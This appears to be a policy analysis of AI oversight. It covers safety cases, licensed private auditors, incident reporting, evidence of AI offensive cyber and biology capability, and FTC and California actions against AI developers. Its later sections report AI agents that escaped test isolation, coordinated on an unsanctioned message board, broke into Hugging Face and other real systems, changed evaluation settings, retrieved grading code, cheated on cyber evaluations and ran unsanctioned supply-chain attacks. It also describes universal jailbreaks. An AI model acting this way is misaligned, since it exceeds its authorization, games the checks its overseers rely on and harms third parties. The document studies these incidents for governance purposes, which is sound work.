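The obvious weakness is that governments know much less about the models than developers do. Amodei acknowledges this problem and connects it with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He says regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and their rules then impose costs without preventing much harm. Bengio and colleagues doubted that governments could build the necessary expertise quickly. They therefore wanted the developer to prove that a model is safe by making a "safety case", a structured argument whose claims others can test against evidence. The government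 would decide how much risk is acceptable, employ experts to examine the argument, and hold the developer liable if a claim later turned out to be false.

It is sensible for the developer to make the safety case and for officials to judge it, because the developer knows its own system best. The government then needs less expertise, but it still needs some, because officials who cannot test a model themselves will have trouble telling a sound safety case from a merely persuasive one.

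### Private governance

Ball accepts that frontier models need oversight but thinks a central government regulator would do it badly. Regulated companies tend to shape their own rules, especially in technical fields where officials defer to the companies' expertise. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose work AI threatens, would also lobby the regulator, for example to require that a licensed professional review AI output. Government agencies adopt new technology slowly. Congress might underfund the regulator even if both parties supported it, as happened to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Developers would also hesitate to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them.

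His alternative works as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a public commission that licenses private standard-setting bodies, preferably several, so that they compete.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. A developer that passes gets a "safe harbour": victims cannot sue it over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. The protection lapses if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
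4. The commission reviews the private bodies and can withdraw a body's licence. All the developers that the body certified then lose their protection.

The fourth rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor, because each developer would depend on how well its auditor supervised its other clients. Ball calls the rule a blunt instrument. It may be too blunt to work as a threat, since a commission could hesitate to strip several careful companies of their protection because another was careless.

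In the invented example, the safe harbour would also cut the amount a certified firm expects to pay for misuse from $1 billion to nothing, so preventing misuse would depend almost entirely on the quality of the audit. A firm that declined to join would still be restrained mainly by the weak incentive of a $1 billion expected bill. Ball is open to limiting the protection to harms below a set amount, such as $500 million in property damage. That would help a great deal, because the disasters that worry security officials are far larger.

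Ball opposes a central regulator, but his list of useful safeguards includes giving models to the government for national security tests before release. In *Leviathan Waking*, he argues that elected politicians should decide how much catastrophic risk the country will tolerate and what counts as unfair conduct. He thinks they are badly placed to judge how serious a particular jailbreak is, because they have little time or technical background and may dislike the company concerned. He therefore called in Hyperdimensional for Congress to pass a law restraining both the industry and the government.

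Ball and Amodei therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects, which he calls "regulatory markets". The phrase is also in the title of a 2023 paper by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, who signed the 2024 article with Bengio and Hinton. Ball names the same paper as one of his main inspirations. The main difference is that Ball would make participation voluntary for developers, while Amodei would make it mandatory. Both men now work for companies that their proposals would cover, since Ball has joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

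### Open-weight and foreign models

A government can oversee only the developers within its jurisdiction. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking, American or British pre-release testing will not stop anyone from downloading it. Rosen and Covino estimate that Chinese AI is seven to eight months behind the American frontier, and AISI estimates a shorter lag for open models on cyber tasks. Ball adds that even leading supporters of export controls on AI chips do not expect the controls to stop China from developing frontier models.

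For foreign models, then, domestic oversight postpones the harm. Holding a model back for six months prevents attacks if maintainers use the time to find and fix the flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit, but it achieves very little if nobody repairs anything. Rosen and Covino similarly argue that Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of Mythos, helps defenders only if warnings reach them in time to patch.

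The government can, however, reach domestic open-weight developers before they publish. Publication is irreversible, so testing beforehand is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. Deciding what to do after a bad result is harder. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so the only choice may be whether to publish it. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the extra risk, but acknowledged that this could change with later models.

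### What delay costs

Developers earn back much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up. Ball wrote that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The invented example gives a rough idea of the costs and benefits. If the firm's $2 billion arrives evenly over forty weeks, each week of delay costs it $50 million. A two-week check costs $100 million and breaks even if it lowers the chance of a $200 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points, from 2% to 1.95%. A thirteen-week check costs $650 million and would have to remove about a sixth of the risk to break even.

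Checking is worth the cost in this example only because we assumed a 2% chance of disaster. If the chance were 0.02%, the expected damage would be $40 million, and even the two-week check would cost more than it could save. Nobody has measured the real probability, and much of the disagreement over whether oversight is worth its cost is about how high that probability is.

The calculations also omit what everyone except the developer loses when a release is delayed, including security. Hyperdimensional reports that Sacks praised OpenAI for making GPT-5.5 widely available because it "may be the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use". A government can reduce this loss by letting defenders use a model while testers examine it, but it then has to choose which defenders get access, and it could easily overlook small organisations.

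Uncertainty about a government test can burden a company more than the test itself, because a company can plan for a two-week test with published criteria but not for one whose length and criteria are unknown. In late June 2026, Ball complained that American developers now needed the government's approval in practice and that nobody knew how to get it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the administration itself did not seem to know what safety standards would satisfy it.

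A check may also miss a dangerous ability, because a model can have the ability and still fail the test. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted large safety margins for decisions that depend on a model staying below a capability limit. Larger margins mean holding back more harmless models.

### Whether restrictions on models restrict speech

In the United States, an order that stops a publication in advance is called a "prior restraint", and courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech. A rule requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model looks much like a prior restraint, particularly if they want to publish the weights.

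The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a licence to publish the source code of a program he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the courts never finally settled the question. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It agreed that code can be speech, but held that the government may regulate what the code does.

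That distinction probably helps supporters of oversight. People read source code to learn how a program works, but almost nobody reads billions of weights, and a rule aimed at a model's ability to break into computers targets what the model does. The objection is stronger when a government tries to control what a model may discuss or stops researchers from publishing their methods. It is weakest against a duty to let officials test a model, which doesn't stop anyone from publishing. A constitutional challenge is therefore more likely to threaten the government's power to block a model than its power to inspect one.

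### Oversight without a power to block

Someone who doubts one of the premises can still accept part of the conclusion. If dangerous capability is likely but has not arrived, a government can pass rules that take effect only when a model reaches a set capability level. Bengio and colleagues proposed such rules for a time when experts disagreed about the pace of progress. If the damage is small enough for developers to pay, liability may be enough. Had the disaster in the invented example cost $40 billion, the firm could have paid in full and would have had the right incentive, if the victims could sue.

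If tests before release are too slow or unreliable, a government can concentrate on what happens afterwards. Ortega, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, designed an "incident regime" that borrows from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Before release, the developer writes a national security case, which is a safety case arguing that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that document counts as an incident, and the developer must report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency coordinates the response. It can then examine the model and the records, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

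Ortega illustrates this with an imaginary attack on an electricity grid. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails tailored to the grid's employees. The developer had claimed in its national security case that the model's safeguards would withstand jailbreaks, so the discovery counts as an incident, and it calls the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid company and tells the police what it knows about the attacker. Twenty days after the report, the agency investigates, with access to the attacker's full exchanges with the model, and finds a new jailbreak that got past the developer's filter. The agency then requires developers to test future models against similar jailbreaks before release.

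This definition of an incident includes near misses, which nuclear operators already report. In 2024 an American operator had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested an imminent meltdown. The definition also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since a vague document is hard to contradict. Ortega suggests that the agency could review the documents before release, which would bring back a form of the advance check that the regime otherwise avoids. The proposal leaves open how to treat open-weight models and whether an agency would have the skill to investigate. It also works best against attacks that develop slowly. A day's notice is much more useful when the emails have gone out but nobody has opened them than when a virus is already spreading.

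The United States has no federal system of this kind. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau can make companies report AI incidents. Mehta also warns that discovering a risk does not mean anyone will act on it, and this warning applies to every form of oversight that only gathers information.

Another compromise makes the test compulsory but leaves the release decision to the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Such a rule would still have some force, because a company that released a model after a bad report would find it hard to plead ignorance in court. But it would ensure testing only if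 CAISI had enough staff to evaluate every frontier release on time. The institute also questioned the framework's reliance on private assessors, who would have to build an industry from scratch. It suggested that a government team could be faster, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

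## What tests and incidents show about AI's offensive cyber capability

The case for oversight starts from the premise that some models can do serious damage. The public evidence for that premise is strongest in hacking. Most of it comes from tests, but since the summer of 2026 some has also come from models that broke into real organisations.

### The evidence up to the end of 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 models. AISI grades hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. In early 2024, the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By late 2025, the best models completed half of them. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could do any expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years' experience.

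Experts also estimated how long each task would take a person. In early 2023, models had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they had the same chance with tasks that take over an hour, and this task length was doubling roughly every eight months.

AISI soon revised this estimate, cutting the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The change raises the implied two-year growth in task length from eightfold to about 34-fold. Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

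Most of these tasks test one skill at a time, and the models of 2025 did badly at attacks with several stages. AISI tests such attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. It published separate results for the first three of one range's nine stages. Models increasingly completed the easiest of the three but seldom the other two. More effort by the testers might have raised the scores a little, since two weeks' work on one model's tools and instructions improved its results on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

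### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In its 7 April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic (2026) described "a striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the company also claimed a leap in hacking ability. It restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders in Project Glasswing to give maintainers time to fix their software before attackers had such a model, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

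AISI tested the model that month and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, ending in a full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a network with industrial equipment.

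AISI's test, The Last Ones, had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The scores probably rose because AISI's first tests used an early internal version, which was weaker than the one Glasswing's participants had from the start. Shah instead concluded that the model had gained new capabilities.

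The distinction between the two versions comes from *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, an independent research group. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch found that some of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos, while others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would barely show in the scores.

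Epoch combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of them on writing exploits, into a single index. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing participants had was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The 90% confidence interval for Mythos is wide, at 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is a clear improvement. In Anthropic's own tests on real software, the model was also much better than its predecessors at writing exploits that let an attacker run any command.

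The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 2.4 times as many serious vulnerabilities in April as in the 2025 baseline, and 3.6 times as many in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching. If these organisations spent three times as much on the search and found three times as many flaws, the new model may have been no better at finding them than the old ones.

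Users of Mythos Preview have reported mixed results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged it to be as good as elite security researchers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from it. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had. Curl is an unusually hard test, because several of those tools had already searched it and any flaws already fixed were no longer there to find.

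Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos may mainly improve on them by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter. This matters in practice because human experts have to check what a model finds, and a model that writes a working exploit has already shown that the flaw is real.

### An attack on a better-defended network

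GPT-5.5 soon completed The Last Ones too, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one company's models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Once several models can take over an undefended network, that kind of range no longer shows which is more capable, so AISI built harder ones.

The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The network has separate office, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks suspicious programs. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately left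 no way in, whereas in earlier ranges it had planted a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. The testers told the models to take control of the research section and gave no other guidance.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful attack as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models designed experiments to learn how the defences worked and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

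The test differed from a real attack in several ways, most of which made the test easier. The conditions in the table come from Zorz's description of AISI's technical report.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No security staff watched the network or responded | Easier than attacking a company with a security team |
| AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Easier than using the public versions |
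| AISI turned off one Windows protection and used software updates from before September 2026 | Easier than attacking an up-to-date network |
| A misconfigured router let a model skip the outer part of the network | Easier than AISI intended |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear, because old systems add weaknesses and cloud tools add defences |
| AISI did not try better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance | Harder than for a well-prepared attacker |

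The lack of security staff probably matters most. An intruder who spends 15 hours trying things out on a company's network creates a lot of detectable activity, and a good security team would have a fair chance of noticing it. The misconfigured router also meant that the models did not have to complete the whole attack AISI intended.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged 100% on individual network attack tasks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gain is smaller than the jump from total failure to total success on Zero Energy, but small gains compound over a long attack. Without retries, a model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time completes a 32-step attack 14% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 72% of the time.

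Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at evading detection, scoring 52% compared with 51%. Irregular concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

OpenAI reached the more worrying conclusion that Astra meets the "critical" threshold for hacking in the company's own safety rules. In its tests, the model took over a browser and then the computer the browser was running on. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. The two companies attacked different targets, and "hardened" has no standard meaning, so both may be right. The rating burdens OpenAI with stronger safeguards, but it also advertises how capable the model is.

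### Break-ins that no user asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of many agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how OpenAI scored the test.

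Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California has since sued the company over it.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers download ready-made code. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to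 hide what they had done.

Other organisations had similar accidents. Meta confirmed one, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and so did Google, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* reported others at a private security tester and at AISI, whose agents acted against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation.

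These incidents show that a model given a hacking task may go well beyond its target, and that one wrong network setting can turn an exercise into a real intrusion. They are poor evidence that a model helping with a spreadsheet might attack someone, because in every case the testers had asked the model to hack something. Filters and account checks aimed at criminals do little to prevent such incidents, since no criminal is involved. OpenAI now plans for both malicious users and models that act without authorisation.

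The incidents are also relevant to when oversight should begin. Much testing takes place before release, so a law that applies only from release would not cover accidents during that testing.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would behave the same way. To prevent another real break-in, it used Petri, a tool in which other AI models simulate the scenario. AISI instructed GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation and turned off the filters that would normally block an unsanctioned attack. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI reported that the model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. The model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects. No real systems were involved, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain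 attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

In OpenAI's own test, the newer model behaved better than the older one, the reverse of AISI's result. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

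The most likely reason is that the tests put the models in different situations. Developers also tend to train new models against known failures, which would help most in tests that resemble those failures. Neither percentage measures the chance that GPT-6 Astra will attack someone in ordinary use, but AISI's result shows that a good score on the developer's test does not rule the behaviour out.

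### Cryptography

When a model finds a flaw in a program, the maintainer can release a fix. A weakness in an encryption method is worse, because it affects every system that uses the method, and replacing the method can take years. Anyone who has stored messages encrypted with that method may also be able to read them later. A full explanation of the weakness is close to a set of instructions for an attack, so the finding is sensitive.

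Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers cannot forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys in bits, which reduces an attacker's work by far more than half. A key that should take 2^128 steps to break would take only 2^64. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find the attack. Publication did little harm because nobody had deployed HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

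On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published further results by an internal Claude model on the wider family of lattice cryptography, which is also meant to resist quantum computers. The main result is a much faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that this method does not break the two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant methods.

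Outside experts could check the work in these two cases. That same week, US officials urged a faster switch to quantum-resistant methods because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Secrecy is reasonable here, but it means the public has to take the officials' word for how serious the discoveries are.

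### How far this supports a claim of national harm

A model that can break into a network threatens a country only if hostile people can use it, defenders fail to stop them in time, and the damage spreads beyond the first victim. The public evidence gets thinner at each of these steps.

The evidence that AI has offensive cyber capability is now very good. Scores on single tasks have risen steeply since 2023, although AISI found in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a pass does not always show hacking skill. Zero Energy is better evidence because a model has to combine many skills and find its own way in. During tests, models have also broken into real systems that nobody had prepared for them.

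Criminals' access to these capabilities is less certain. AISI and Anthropic's partners used models that were not available to the public, or versions with the safeguards turned off. A criminal would have to get past the safeguards, but AISI wrote in its Trends Report that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Jailbreaking is getting harder, at least for some models. In tests, an expert needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against requests for help with biological weapons, and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later. AISI usually found safeguards against other kinds of request easier to get past.

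An attacker can also wait for an open-weight model. In a joint assessment with CAISI in July 2026, AISI found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. But if open models stay only months behind, people will be able to download a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra in 2027.

Price will then matter as much as skill. At $168 an attack, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts. Many hospitals and small companies have weaker defences than Zero Energy had, and few have staff watching the network all night.

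Much less is known about whether defenders would stop such attacks. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy included people responding to intrusions, and Irregular's results suggest that hiding is one of the models' weaker skills. AISI also did not directly measure in Zero Energy how much the models would help a human attacker.

Suspected AI attacks on governments come closest to direct evidence of national harm. In late November 2026, Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach in an online system for export permits and briefly took it offline. The government also reported unauthorised activity across its networks over several weeks and warned that some services might have to close temporarily, according to *Canada's AI cyberattack warning* (Percival, 2026). SecurityWeek reported that an attack on the European Commission, detected in October, exposed the names and email addresses of its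 training site's users.

These incidents, like the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, are serious, but the known damage is far from a national disaster. AI's role is also uncertain. The Canadian government said only that the activity apparently involved AI tools, according to ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Even when investigators confirm that attackers used a model, they may not be able to tell whether the attack would have failed without it.

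The evidence is strong enough to justify testing every new frontier model for hacking ability. It also supports the NCSC's advice, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in these models changes the risk for all organisations. An official who wants to block a particular model needs further evidence, including what the model adds to those already available and how well its safeguards work.

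### Biology and chemistry

The public evidence on biological and chemical weapons is weaker, and much of it concerns older models. In AISI's Trends Report, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than experts with doctorates on difficult open questions, and almost 90% higher on questions about why an experiment failed.

A model that answers questions well may still not help someone make a weapon, so studies of uplift, which measure how much a model helps people, are more informative. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. AISI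 also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more did better, but this may be because more determined people asked more questions.

These results show that models help beginners with steps that used to need training, but not that a beginner could get the materials, complete every step and produce a working weapon. Testers cannot run that experiment, and there has been no biological counterpart to the Hugging Face break-in to show what happens outside a test. The argument for caution about biology therefore depends more on how bad the worst case would be than on evidence that it is likely.

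## Consumer protection: AI as a product that may deceive or injure its users

A security agency wants to know what an enemy could do with a model, while consumer law protects the people who buy or use the model from the company that makes it. The company does wrong if it deceives its customers, treats them unfairly or sells them a defective product, whether or not the country is in danger.

In the United States, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs enforce consumer protection law, usually after an injury or a false claim. They rely on internal documents, customer complaints, and comparisons between what a company advertised and how its product performed. If they win, the company may have to change its practices and, depending on the law, pay fines, refunds or damages.

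### Deception and unfairness under Section 5

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Deception and unfairness have separate tests, and the FTC has to meet only one of them. Under a policy statement that the agency issued in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
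2. It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their decisions about the product.

The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

Suppose a developer advertises its model as "safe against misuse". If readers take this to mean that nobody can get the model to help with a crime, the claim is almost certainly false, given how often AISI has found universal jailbreaks. The developer would answer that it only meant it had taken sensible precautions. The outcome would depend partly on the audience. A bank's security team knows that no software is perfectly safe, but a parent may take the phrase literally. The developer could also mislead by omission, for example by publishing a test in which its filters stopped 99% of harmful requests but not disclosing a jailbreak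 that it knows defeats them.

An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC can ask which tests a developer relied on and whether they support the wording. It may not need to prove that the model is unsafe. In 2025 the FTC settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was 53% accurate when tested on general text. Claims about safeguards are harder to test, because the result depends on how hard the testers try to get past them.

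The materiality requirement fits security claims poorly, because someone who uses a model to write emails has little reason to care whether a stranger can use it to attack a hospital. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, which would usually be enough to establish materiality, but a developer could contest the presumption.

A practice can be unfair even if the company has said nothing false. Under the test Congress wrote into the statute in 1994, the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition.

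If a developer released a capable hacking model with weak safeguards, the FTC could probably meet the first two conditions. A cyberattack can cost people money or delay their medical care, and most victims cannot avoid it. Weighing the injury against the benefits to defenders would be much harder. The FTC would need evidence of uplift, which company documents may not contain.

Courts have applied the unfairness test even when the victims never dealt with the company. Neovi ran a website that let people create cheques without proving they owned the bank account, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. In 2010 a federal appeals court held Neovi itself responsible for the injury because it knew about the fraud and kept running the service without proper checks.

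The present FTC may not want to go that far with AI. In 2024 the agency obtained an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, objected that a tool does not become illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, after Ferguson had become chairman. That decision is compatible with the Neovi case, because the FTC could show widespread fraud through Neovi's site but only the possibility of fraud with Rytr. A case about a frontier model would therefore be much stronger with evidence of actual misuse, which may not exist until people have been harmed.

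Section 5 also gives the FTC little power to obtain refunds or fines. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the agency could not go straight to court for refunds under the provision it had long used, and the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. It usually obtains an order, often lasting twenty years, and can seek more than $50,000 for each breach of that order.

### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

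The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI organisations (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). The investigation began in the summer and concerns possible violations of the FTC Act. One official said that Ferguson had opened it before the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in happened in July, so this is hard to reconcile with a senior official's remark in late September that the investigation had started "a few weeks ago".

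On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each ran to more than 50 pages. The agency asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. FTC lawyers can compare the promises in a company's marketing with its incident records, which is how they would normally build a deception case. The records on safeguards could also support an unfairness claim.

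Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the company had warned them it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that it said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Ferguson also co-heads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which makes it harder to treat the investigation as separate from the administration's AI policy.

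The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and they do not mean that it has found a violation. The agency also plans to ask METR for information, which could include technical evidence that the FTC would struggle to produce itself.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law.

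The deception claim concerns what OpenAI said about its testing. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes, isolated environments secure enough to hold them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models and, weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint therefore calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it.

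OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack. Anthropic, Google and Meta did have similar accidents, but that is a weak answer to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI promised and whether the promise was accurate.

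In Bonta's investigation, OpenAI acknowledged to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two totals may be based on different definitions of an incident, but a gap this large is a good reason to distrust voluntary disclosure.

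The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give Bonta detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, even under subpoena. It mostly handed over public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) described this as an accusation that OpenAI had obstructed the state's investigations. A judge can now order the company to produce more, but disputes over documents can take months.

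California has sued both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. It wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return improperly obtained money. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million Californians who had received a misleading safety claim, the penalty would be $5 billion.

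The nuisance claim matters more for catastrophic risk, because it protects the general public as well as customers. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the community shares, such as clean air or a passable road. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. Courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply the doctrine to an opioid manufacturer.

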